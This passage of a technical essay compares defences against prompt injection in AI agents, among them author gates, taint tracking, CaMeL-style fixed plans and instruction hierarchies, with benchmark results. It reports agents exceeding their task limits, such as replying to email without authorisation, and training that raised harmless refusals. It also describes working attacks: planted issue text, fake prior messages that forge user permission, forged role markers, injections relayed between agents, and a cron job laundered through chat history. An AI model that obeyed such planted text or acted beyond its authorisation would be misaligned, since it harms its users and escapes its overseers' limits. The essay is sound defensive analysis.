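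The planner can also ask the user to endorse a text, which then enters the context without lowering the context's level. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a trusted context. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking the user to approve each one. But the endorsement covers the whole email, so it would also cover an eleventh item that an attacker had added and the user had missed.

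On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini, the agents completed the following share of tasks without any human approval:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with tracking | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 versus 75.7 per cent). These figures assume that people approve every legitimate request and reject every malicious one.

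The researchers also used WASP, a benchmark with imitations of GitLab and Reddit, and hid everything the sites' users had written. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia resisted all of them and never needed an approval. However, the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent didn't need the hidden text. A gate that deleted the text would presumably have done as well.

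### When the agent can no longer act

Many useful tasks do require an agent to act on outside text, and two systems from summer 2026 approach that problem differently.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) prevents the planner's level from falling. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and software tracks the labels through every step and branch. If any step would use a value that isn't trusted enough, the software rejects the whole plan. Otherwise it carries out the plan exactly as written, and no tool result returns to the planner. Results stay in storage with their labels, and when the user makes another request, the planner sees only descriptions of them, such as "invoice from Acme".

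This keeps untrusted data out of the planner but does not make that data usable. On AgentDojo, the label checks reduced the task completion rate from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent, mostly by rejecting plans that fed outside data into sensitive tools. The attack success rate fell only from 0.4 to 0.0 per cent, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped all but 4 of 949 attacks. In a version with several requests per session, the completion rate fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent and the attack success rate from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

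The labels therefore added little protection against these attacks, while preventing the agent from completing many tasks. They would matter more against an attacker who planted a false account number for a later payment, because the plan could use that number without departing from its steps. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their tests hardly covered such delayed attacks. They suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by labelling individual fields and allowing narrow endorsements after an explicit check.

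*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) deals with what happens after the software blocks an action. It proves that reading more text can never unblock an action that needs a higher level of trust, because the agent's level is the minimum of the levels of everything it has read. The system reports which of its permitted remedies would work. An authorised person or program can approve the blocked call once, which leaves the agent's level unchanged. Approved software can convert the data into a safer form, for example by removing secrets. The agent can also do the risky reading in a disposable branch.

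A branch is a copy of the agent that starts with the same transcript and the same level. When the branch reads untrusted text, its level falls but the main agent's does not. Before the branch starts, the main agent fixes the form of the answer, which may contain yes-or-no values, limited numbers and choices from a list, but no free text. The software checks the answer against this form and discards the branch's transcript.

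For the calendar program, a branch could read Cy's issue and return the issue number, a severity and the component "date handling". The main agent would remain at level 2 and could still change the code. But it would be told only that date handling has a serious bug, and not that the end time is missing, unless someone had included that in the list of possible answers. Cy could also make the branch report a false severity. Restricting the answers limits what an attacker can say but doesn't ensure that it is true, so the operator has to decide whether to trust the returned values.

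On a benchmark of 20 company workflows that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote themselves, APPA completed 88 to 90 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88 per cent to 56.5 per cent without branches and to 35 per cent without the suggested remedies, but in both cases the attacks still failed. Two configurations based on FIDES completed 36 to 46 per cent of the tasks and let through 26 to 35 per cent of attacks. These results are weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the researchers wrote the policies for those configurations and left out some rules that the benchmark tests, such as who exactly may receive a document.

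### Evidence for a particular action

A branch or an endorsement applies to a whole text, even if the text contains both the information an agent needs and an attack. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to take the amount and account number from the bill, but an attacker has added a note to send the same amount to another account as a service charge. A tracker blocks both payments if the bill is untrusted and allows both if the user endorses it.

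ARGUS records which texts and actions led to which others, and uses this record to check each action that would change something:

1. When a text arrives, a model divides it into passages and marks each as benign or anomalous. A passage that refers to a company policy, for example, is anomalous if the agent has never seen such a policy.
2. When the agent proposes an action, a model traces each argument, such as the account number, to the passages that support it.
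3. If any argument rests on an anomalous passage, another check asks whether the benign passages alone would support the same action.
4. A last check compares the action with limits drawn from the user's original request.

Untrusted text can therefore justify an action if this chain holds. Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS with GPT-4o-mini on 320 attacks written to fit their surroundings. ARGUS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 28.8 to 3.8 per cent, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 92.5 to 87.5 per cent. When the benchmark's creators revised the attacks with full knowledge of the defence, 5.9 per cent succeeded. Without the step that marks passages, 25.0 per cent of the original attacks succeeded.

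That step is also the weak point, because a model has to read the attacker's text and judge whether it belongs. ARGUS might accept Cy's account of the crash as evidence for a change to the program and reject the helper package as unsupported, but it might also accept the package as a reasonable workaround. An author gate doesn't have to make this judgement, but it has to admit or block Cy's two sentences together.

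### Influence inside a model

ARGUS has to judge the evidence because nobody can determine exactly which part of a context caused a model's output. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one assignment to the next. But a language model combines all its input at every step, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating the sources afterward as an open research problem.

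FIDES therefore treats everything in the context as having influenced everything the model produces. Once the planner has inspected Cy's issue, even a sentence it copies word for word from Ana counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues mention a less restrictive method, which identifies the messages that seem to have influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone. The new response can't repeat anything from the omitted messages, although those messages may still have affected which ones were omitted.

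Taint tracking also does not block some implicit flows. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data does not flow directly to the wrong place. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Preventing this would require forbidding nearly every outward action after the agent had read anything secret, which they consider too restrictive.

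Strict integrity avoids the problem of tracing influence. As Denning points out for the equivalent secrecy rules, fixed limits on both reading and writing cover implicit flows automatically, because a program can't pass on the influence of something it never read. An author gate has the same advantage for every text it removes, and it needs only one comparison per item. However, the agent loses the information in those texts, which tracking can keep available.

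### A gate with tracking behind it

An operator can use both, because the author records that a gate uses can also supply the labels for a tracker. Text at or above the minimum level would enter the context. The software would replace each item below that level with a labelled placeholder, as Nikolić and colleagues did with outside content on web pages. The agent could then pass the item to a tool without reading it, put a restricted question to a separate model, or ask a maintainer for an endorsement.

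If Ana asked the agent to apply Ben's fix without naming it, the agent could ask her whether she meant the hidden comment. If she said yes, the agent could copy Ben's three lines into a draft pull request without reading them. Until Ana merged the draft, it would stay at level 1, and a policy would have to stop the agent from running the code with its own credentials.

Tracking can also repair a weakness of the gate itself, which let Ana reach billing through an agent whose token was too broad. Costa and colleagues point out that an integrity label can be the set of people who may have written a text. When the agent combines two texts, the software takes the union of their sets. Write W for the set belonging to the agent's context. A policy could then allow an action x only if

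x ∈ P(w) for every w in W

With W = {Ana}, the agent may change the calendar program but may not read billing, even though its token allows both. If the agent also reads Ben's comment, W becomes {Ana, Ben} and the agent may only read the calendar repository and comment there. The operator no longer needs to find one minimum level that suits every action.

The rule would sometimes block legitimate work. If an administrator asks about billing after the agent has read Ana's comment, the agent can't open the repository, even though the administrator could. The administrator would have to approve that one call, and a confidentiality label would then have to keep the answer out of the public thread.

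## Comparison with capability systems

An author gate limits who can influence an agent. A capability system gives the agent a few specific permissions instead of full access to its user's account, which limits what the agent can do once someone has influenced it.

### References that carry permission

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits a specific use of it. The idea goes back to a design for shared computers that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published in 1966. Each running job has a list of capabilities, which it can change only through the operating system. One entry might let the job read a block of memory, and another might let it read and write a different block. The job refers to a resource by the position of its entry in the list, so it can't refer to a resource that isn't listed.

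A job can also start a subordinate job and choose what that job may use. *Early Capability Architectures*, a textbook chapter, lists the operations for this in Dennis and Van Horn's design. "Grant" copies a capability, with specified access rights, to the subordinate's list, and "ungrant" deletes it. Similarly, an administrator who can read every repository could start an agent that can read only the calendar repository. Cy could still write "billing" in an issue, but that would not give the agent access to billing.

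### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes the incident that made the case for capabilities convincing. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler recorded statistics in a file called STAT in that directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.
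3. Users could name a file in which the compiler should put debugging output.
4. SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned the name and gave it as the output file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The compiler had permission, so the system agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had one authority from Tymshare and another from the user, but no way to state which it was using. Hardy explains that checking file names would not have helped, because some users had good reasons to write to other directories, even SYSX, and BILL was not the only sensitive file there. Tymshare instead added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. That would have protected BILL, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities, and resources other than files also needed protection.

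In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to write to BILL couldn't give the compiler a capability to write to it, so the attack would fail without any check on names.

### The same confusion in an agent

In the GitHub attack of May 2025, a stranger used an issue to direct the agent to private repositories, which the agent could read because it had the owner's credentials. The issue corresponds to the file name, and the credentials correspond to the compiler's permission for SYSX.

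An agent is easier to misuse than the compiler was. Tymshare's user could choose a file but not what the compiler did with it, whereas a stranger's text can also change what an agent does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare's command would not help much, because a model that has read both Ana's and Cy's text can't reliably tell whose request it is carrying out.

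Nobody can misuse a capability that the agent doesn't have, so The Record, a news site, is too pessimistic about capabilities when it says in its report on the post that the traditional remedies for confused deputies don't apply to language models. The warning is fair for the capabilities the agent does have. If one agent answers the administrator's questions about billing and also handles public issues, it holds capabilities for both, and Cy's text can influence which it uses. The compiler's code fixed in advance which capability to use for which file, and an agent would need a similar plan before it reads anything by Cy.

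### CaMeL's fixed plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", makes such a plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design. Suppose Ana asks an agent to send Ben a summary of the open crash reports:

1. A planning model reads Ana's request, but none of the reports. It writes a short program that fetches the reports, has them summarised and sends the summary to Ben.
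2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. For the summary, the interpreter passes the reports to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable, which the planning model never reads.
4. The interpreter records each value's sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and these records, then allows or refuses the call.

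If Cy's report contains an instruction to publish the billing code, the second model may repeat it in the summary. But the program has no step that reads billing, so Ben only receives a strange summary. In effect, the planning model has an author gate that admits only text from the person making the request.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends a message there. An attacker who can post in the channel could supply a different address, and the plan would still run as written. A policy can stop this by refusing any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

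CaMeL uses the term "capabilities" for its records of each value's sources and permitted readers, but these records don't give access to anything. They are closer to the labels used in information-flow control, where a value's sources determine its integrity and its permitted readers determine its confidentiality. A value computed from other values inherits their records. The main difference from Microsoft's FIDES is that CaMeL's planner can never read untrusted text, while the FIDES planner can but becomes less trusted when it does.

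### Tests of CaMeL

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *ToolFence* (2026) also tested CaMeL and found it much slower than simple filters.

CaMeL fails some tasks partly because its planner has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. For example, the planner can't work out how to fix Cy's crash before anyone has read what causes it. The second model could write a fix and the program could put it in a draft pull request, but the fix would still count as untrusted.

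The plan can also include choices that an attacker can influence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a screen, whose plans may have to allow for things like cookie notices. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice fooled the agent, even though the attacker had added no step to the plan. Having other models check the screen did not reliably stop such attacks. The basic version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the version with the strongest checks used 6.57 times as many.

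CaMeL normally applies its policies while the plan is running. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan first. One of its rules is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every possible path", so no path through the plan may send money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, a model checker returns that path, and the planning model uses it to repair the plan. This happens before the agent calls any tools, so there is nothing to undo. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it has to simplify loops.

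Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that CaMeL fully protects the choice of actions and the flow of data, but not the agent's judgement. They define that protection as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the material it has to read and δ an irrelevant addition by an attacker. For example, a sentence in a scientific paper that praises the paper should not change a reviewing agent's score. CaMeL can't guarantee this, because the second model still reads the sentence and its score goes where the plan says. An author gate can guarantee it for text it excludes, but a reviewing agent has to read the paper.

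CaMeL also assumes that tools work as described. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw in a public catalogue. Once installed, such an add-on can steal passwords without misleading the model, so neither a fixed plan nor an author gate would stop it.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

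The first two agents followed their plans. But the coordinator's plan put the summary, including the attacker's instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model read the instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data out.

The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. They address this by splitting each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their records of sources and readers.

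The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo for several agents. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 per cent with the split requests. Without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the test measured only whether attackers could change the plans.

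On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and splitting the requests lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

The finding also matters for a precaution OpenClaw recommends, in which an agent without tools summarises untrusted content and passes the summary to the main agent. This keeps the original wording away from the main agent, but a free-text summary can still carry the attacker's instruction.

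### OpenClaw's tools depend on who asks

OpenClaw chooses which tools its assistant can use at the start of each turn, based on the permissions of the person who made the request. The assistant doesn't fix its plan in advance. OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* acknowledges that other people's text can still influence a turn that the owner starts, and recommends treating these controls only as an additional layer of defence.

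One of the restricted tools is `cron`, which schedules jobs. Only the owner can use it. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the jobs keep running after the conversation that created them ends.

Suppose Ana owns the calendar team's assistant and has put Ben on the allowlist:

1. On Monday, Ben asks the assistant to install the newest version of the helper package every night. Ben isn't the owner, so the assistant doesn't have `cron` in this turn and says it can't schedule the job.
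2. Ben's request stays in the channel's history.
3. On Tuesday, Ana asks the assistant to set up the nightly jobs the team still needs. She is thinking of the date tests. Because she is the owner, the assistant now has `cron`.
4. The model finds Ben's request in the history and schedules the installation.

OpenClaw applied its rule correctly on both days. Ben still got a job he was not allowed to create, because he described it and Ana's turn supplied the permission, much as the user supplied the file name BILL and the compiler supplied the permission to overwrite that file. The context setting "allowlist" doesn't prevent this, since Ben is on the list.

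OpenClaw has had a fault with a similar effect, described in an advisory GitHub published in April 2026. One of its modes collects waiting messages and processes them as a batch. The software used the last sender's permissions for the whole batch, so if Ben's request came first and Ana's last, Ben's ran with Ana's permissions. OpenClaw now splits such batches by the senders' permissions. Ben's request therefore runs with the right tools, but the model can still act on it when it appears as history in Ana's turn.

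OpenClaw does carry restrictions forward to helper agents. If a rule limits Ben's tools and his turn starts a helper, the helper keeps the same limits, even if Ana makes a request in the meantime. OpenClaw does not attach those limits to the text Ben wrote.

### Permissions that all authors share

If each text had a label listing its possible authors, as in taint tracking, the agent could follow a stricter rule and keep only the permissions that every author in its context has. In the example, Ben's message would remove `cron` from Ana's turn, so the agent could schedule neither his job nor the date tests she wanted.

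The set of shared permissions shrinks quickly as more people are included. Suppose the assistant's four tools let it post messages, read the team's files, run commands and schedule jobs. Ana may use all four, Ben may only post messages and read files, and the company's administrator may do everything except read files. The only permission all three share is posting messages.

| Text in the context | Tools the agent keeps |
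|---|---|
| Ana's request | Post, read files, run commands, schedule jobs |
| The same, plus Ben's message | Post, read files |
| The same, plus the administrator's message | Post |
| The same, plus a stranger's web page | None |

After reading the third message, the agent can do less than it could do for any one of the three people alone. Once it reads the web page, it cannot even reply, because the page's author has no permissions in the team's chat.

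If each author independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding a particular permission, the chance that all of them held it would be 35 per cent for ten authors and 12 per cent for twenty. Colleagues' permissions usually overlap more than that, but a single outsider is enough to remove any permission that outsiders lack. The rule therefore also lets Cy disable Ana's assistant by posting in the channel. OpenClaw avoids this by choosing tools according to who makes the request, which is a good reason for its design in a busy chat.

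An author gate can enforce the same condition, that every author may do whatever the agent may do, by removing authors' messages instead of the agent's tools. Before giving the assistant `cron` for Ana's turn, the software could leave out every message from people who may not schedule jobs. Ana could then schedule the date tests, but the assistant would not know what Ben had said about them.

CaMeL's records allow a narrower check, because a policy can check who wrote the text behind each argument. The plan from Ana's request would extract the proposed jobs from the channel's history and schedule them one by one. The policy would refuse the job that came from Ben and allow one that Ana had described herself. The assistant could then tell Ana that Ben proposed the refused job and ask whether she wants it. This works only if the second model extracts each job from an identifiable message. If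 it merges Ana's and Ben's suggestions into one list, every job on the list has both of them as sources.

### Origin is not permission

*ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can read a harmless conversation between a user and an agent but can't change it. The attacker later places one message in a web page, email or tool result. The message cites a true detail from the conversation to justify an unauthorised action. For example, if the user's bank transfer had failed, the message could present a payment to the attacker as the missing step.

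In the calendar project, Ana might mention in a public thread that the date tests failed on the new machine. An attacker could then write on a web page that installing the helper package completes the failed set-up. An agent that checked the claim about the failure would trace it to Ana, but Ana never asked for the package.

Han and colleagues conclude that "only independent action-level policy can establish permission to act". Attacks that cited real details succeeded more often than the standard attacks in all four groups of AgentDojo tasks and in both groups of a second benchmark, InjecAgent. Injection detectors and warnings in the prompt made these attacks less successful but didn't stop them all. The size of the increase from citing real details is uncertain because the paper's abstract and main table give different overall success rates for AgentDojo. The researchers did not test a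 policy that checks permission for each action, so their conclusion about permission rests on argument rather than experiment.

The argument is sound and also applies to author gates. An author gate could exclude the attacker's web page, but admitting a comment by Ana establishes only that she wrote it. Whether the agent may install a package because of that comment is a separate decision.

### What each approach stops

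Suppose a coding agent has capabilities to read and change the calendar repository, and no others. The table compares that limit with an author gate at m = 2 on an agent that has the organisation-wide token:

| Attack | Stopped by the author gate | Stopped by the limited capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cy's issue tells the agent to publish the billing code | Yes | Yes |
| Cy's issue tells the agent to add the helper package to the calendar program | Yes | No |
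| A thief with Ana's account tells the agent to publish the billing code | No | Yes |
| A triage agent repeats Cy's helper package suggestion in a comment | No | No |

The second attack gets past the capabilities because the agent's ordinary work requires permission to change the calendar program. A narrower capability, such as one that covers only the file with the date code, would stop this attack but not a harmful change to that file. The third attack gets past the gate because the comment comes from a trusted account. A team that faces both attacks therefore needs both the capabilities and the gate.

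The triage agent's comment gets past both defences even when they work together, because GitHub's automation account ranks as "approved" and the coding agent is allowed to change the calendar program. To stop the comment, the gate would have to use the kind of record CaMeL keeps, which would still list Cy among the comment's sources.

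## Comparison with instruction hierarchies

The defences compared so far are software around the model. An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of message sources that the model learns in training, so that it follows the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. An author gate withholds Cy's suggestion to install the helper package from the model, whereas a model with an instruction hierarchy reads the suggestion and should then disregard it.

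### Training a model to ignore what it has read

The idea of an instruction hierarchy comes from OpenAI. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. It proposed four ranks, from highest to lowest: the developer's system message, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool results.

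A model can't simply ignore the lower ranks. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so. The researchers therefore generated two kinds of training example:

- For instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
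- For instructions that don't fit, the model learned to give the answer it would have given without seeing them.

Write h for the higher-ranked text, l for an unwanted instruction below it and M for the model's answer. The second kind of training aims at

M(h, l) = M(h)

An author gate satisfies this equation exactly for any text it removes, because the model receives only h. Training can only approximate the equation, but a trained model keeps the harmless information around l.

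The researchers assumed that every instruction in a web page was unwanted. They trained one model to write injections into search results, then trained another to answer as though the injections weren't there.

Wallace and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing it with a version trained without these examples. Robustness improved by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack left out of the training. The training worked much better than explaining the ranking in the system message. However, the model refused more often than before on two sets of harmless requests chosen to resemble attacks. They expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

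### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition ranks instructions by five levels of authority: Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline (OpenAI, 2025). Tool results, file attachments and quoted text in any message have no authority by default, so the model should treat instructions in them as information.

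A user can delegate authority to such text, sometimes without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally wants it to follow the project's README and relevant code comments. The model must judge which instructions the user would want it to follow. It should ignore those unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask the user when a plausible instruction could have serious side effects.

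The Spec also says that when a user pastes text without quotation marks, the model should try to infer where the pasted part begins and treat that part as quoted. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes an article on productivity whose last line is an instruction to search the user's email, and the assistant asks whether the user meant to request the search. An author gate can't infer which text was pasted, but a model may notice that a sentence Ana has pasted from Cy has nothing to do with what she wants.

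OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI announced a reorganisation around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision updates the rules for resolving conflicts and explains how a model should use conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text philosophically and practically similar to an earlier version.

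Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on fixed rules and aims for a model that understands its situation well enough to construct the rules itself. Anthropic names three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Ana is a principal while she is using the agent, but if a colleague starts the run and the agent fetches her comment, her write access to the repository alone doesn't make her one.

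### Ana and Cy in the same tool result

Both companies rank people by their part in the conversation. An author gate ranks them by what they may do in the project. Suppose Ana asks an agent to fix the calendar program's crash, and she has also posted a warning in the thread against installing the helper package. The agent fetches the thread with a tool:

| Text | How it reaches the model | Authority in the October 2025 Model Spec | Integrity level |
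|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | User message | User | 2 |
| Ana's warning | Tool result | None | 2 |
| Ben's fix | Tool result | None | 1 |
| Cy's issue | Tool result | None | 0 |

Cy recommends the package and Ana warns against it, but the hierarchy puts both statements at the same rank. The model has to choose between them by their content or by what it can guess about who wrote them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general limit of existing hierarchies, which give every instruction in one type of message the same privilege. The same problem arises in a group chat if administrators and ordinary members all count as "the user".

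Ana could delegate authority to everyone in the thread by writing "do what the discussion says", but that would include Cy. She could instead tell the agent to follow only her own comments. The model would then have to apply that rule itself, using whatever usernames the tool result contains.

Ranking by channel can also raise the authority of a stranger's text. If a workflow inserts Cy's issue into the message that starts the run, Cy's words arrive with the user's authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes this mistake worse, because the model has learned to give more influence to anything with a privileged tag. Wang and colleagues advise passing the agent only an issue's number, which avoids the problem.

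### How well models keep to a ranking

OpenAI tests its models against the whole Model Spec with 596 short conversations, which another model grades. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The conversations cover much besides conflicts between sources, and they leave out attacks and agents, so these figures are weak evidence of how a model would treat a stranger's comment in a tool result.

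Zhang and colleagues tested conflicts between instructions with up to 12 privilege levels. In their coding tasks, the model receives 12 instructions about style, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces, each tagged with a privilege number. It must write a working program that follows the highest-ranked instruction whenever instructions conflict. Other tasks, based on 46 real agents, use up to seven levels. Of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7 per cent of the 853 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent, although OpenAI had reported over 99 per cent for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks.

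One error fails the whole task, so a model that independently followed each of six winning instructions 90 per cent of the time would pass only 53 per cent of tasks. The results still show two weaknesses that matter for labels. Accuracy fell by between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points when the researchers went from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, though the test doesn't separate the effect of more levels from that of more conflicts. GPT-5.4 also lost 8.4 points on the coding tasks when the researchers expressed the same ranking in a different number format. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's coding score from 15.5 to 60.9 per cent.

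Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested attackers who adapt, whereas nobody in the previous experiment was trying to deceive the model. The attacks targeted an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for a task such as a summary. A second model, which could read the assistant's standing instructions, wrote emails meant to make it send a reply. After each failure, the second model received feedback and tried again, up to 15 times in each of three separate runs.

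The attack succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for unrefined emails. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3 per cent on GPT-5.4 to 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The most common method was to include a fake earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The assistant identified the unrefined email as an injection but treated the fake message as the user's own words.

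The assistant's instructions made the attack easier by telling the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user. The attack also counted as a success if the assistant sent any reply, even a harmless one. Still, the central mistake was about who wrote a message, and ordinary software could have checked that against the user's mail system, which has a record of every message the user sent and no record of the fake one.

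Safety training can make this kind of judgement worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had not authorised a reply but the email falsely claimed that someone had, Llama replied in 54.0 per cent of cases and SecAlign in 88.2 per cent. The figures were nearly as high for emails without a false claim (49.8 and 85.1 per cent), so both models often exceeded the limits of their task even without an attack. SecAlign may have learned to resist the typical wording of attacks without learning to check whose permission it had.

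### The argument that injection is permanent

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw a larger conclusion from these failures, which they first published in May 2026. Suppose an email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the statement is true. Their argument runs as follows:

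1. An agent sometimes has to decide on the basis of a claim it can't verify.
2. An attacker can sometimes make a false claim that looks exactly like a true one.
3. The agent then has the same information in both cases, so it acts with the same probability, p.
4. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p.

The two error rates add up to 100 per cent, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. Better training can change p but can't reduce both error rates at once.

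The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on the first two premises. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that such a pair of cases exists in every deployment. The best reply to the argument is that the two cases no longer look the same if the agent can check in a trusted system whether the department head approved the refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that attackers can keep inventing new situations, while each means of verification covers only some of them. They also expect more unverifiable claims as agents work with less supervision.

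The proof also treats the two errors as equal and ignores how often each occurs. Let q be the share of attacks among requests that look the same, c the harm from carrying out an attack and b the cost of blocking a legitimate request. Acting is the better choice if

q × c < (1 − q) × b

An agent can accept being fooled occasionally when it adds a label to an issue, because c is so small, but it should refuse to install a package on a machine that holds passwords, or ask first. An attacker can raise q by sending more messages, so limiting c, for example by narrowing the agent's permissions, works better than relying on an estimate of q. Agents may always fall for some injections, but those injections need not all be serious.

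An author gate verifies only which account wrote a text. That separates Ana's comment from an imitation posted by Cy, but the trade-off remains for claims by strangers. For those claims, the gate in effect sets p to 0, so it blocks all reports from outsiders, true or false, including Cy's accurate description of the crash. If someone steals Ana's account, the ambiguity returns for trusted authors too.

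### Showing the model each author's privileges

A system could instead let the model read everything, with each text labeled by its author's privileges. The harness would mark Ana's warning "write access" and Cy's issue "no access". The agent could then learn about the crash from Cy and still prefer Ana's advice on the package.

Evidence is mixed on whether models use such labels well. In the memory experiment by Zhan, Guo and colleagues, correct labels prevented most unauthorised actions, though one model did much worse. In the package-choice experiment by Louck and colleagues, naming each publisher changed nothing. The test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to this design, but its privilege numbers were random and its conflicts concerned matters like indentation. None of these experiments labelled comments with their authors' actual repository permissions and then let an adaptive attacker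 write some of them.

A ranking also needs a lower limit. Zhang and colleagues told their models to "follow as many instructions as possible" and to consult the privilege numbers only when instructions conflicted. If Ana asks for the date tests and Cy asks for the helper package, an agent following that rule would do both, because the requests don't conflict. The operator therefore has to add a rule that authors below a certain level may supply information but not instructions. The model then has to recognise an instruction even when Cy writes it as a fact, such as "the tests only pass with the helper package installed".

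Labels inside the context are text, so an attacker can imitate them. *When Context Gets Root* cites attacks that use forged role markers to make a tool result look more privileged. To prevent this, the harness would have to remove anything in a comment that resembles one of its labels. Zhang and colleagues mention the danger of false privilege tags but leave it for later research.

Labels seem most useful for text that has already passed a gate. For an agent that can change code, the gate could admit Ana and Ben's text and withhold Cy's issue. The model would then use the labels to decide whose view counts if Ana and Ben disagree. If it misread a label, it would follow a known contributor instead of a maintainer. That could still do damage, but an attacker would first need an account the project had reason to recognise.

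### Where each defence fails

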